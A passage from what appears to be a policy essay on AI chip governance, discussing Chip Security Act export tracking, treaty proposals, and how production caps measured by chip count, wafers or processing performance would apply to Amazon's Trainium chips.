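The June text makes little use of suppliers. It exempts companies that only fabricate chips, such as TSMC, from the security requirements. The Commerce Department may record each exported chip's location and user, and may ask anyone involved in its design, manufacture or sale for information. Alchip could receive such a request about exported chips. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, argues that the record should be compulsory because it could later help verify a treaty. The point is sound, though Rehman has no legal training. Even if the department kept this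 record of exports, it would leave out most Trainium chips.

### Limits on production

A treaty could go further and cap the number of AI chips companies make. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* instead proposes an agreement that would ban members from using their chips for excessively risky training and restrict non-members' access to the most advanced chips. If the US joined, the ban would cover Amazon's own use of Trainium.

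A production cap would cover Trainium only if it applied at the factory. A limit on sales would restrict Nvidia while leaving Amazon free to make chips for itself, and Nvidia's customers would have a strong reason to rent Trainium instead.

The effect of a limit also depends on its unit of measurement. Under a limit on the number of chips, Amazon could replace a million Trainium3 chips with a million Trainium4 chips and get at least three times the 8-bit computing power. A limit on wafers would be easy to check at TSMC, but better yields would still allow more chips, up to 38% more in the earlier example. A limit on total processing performance would avoid both problems, but inspectors would need to know the number of finished chips and the tested speed of each model.
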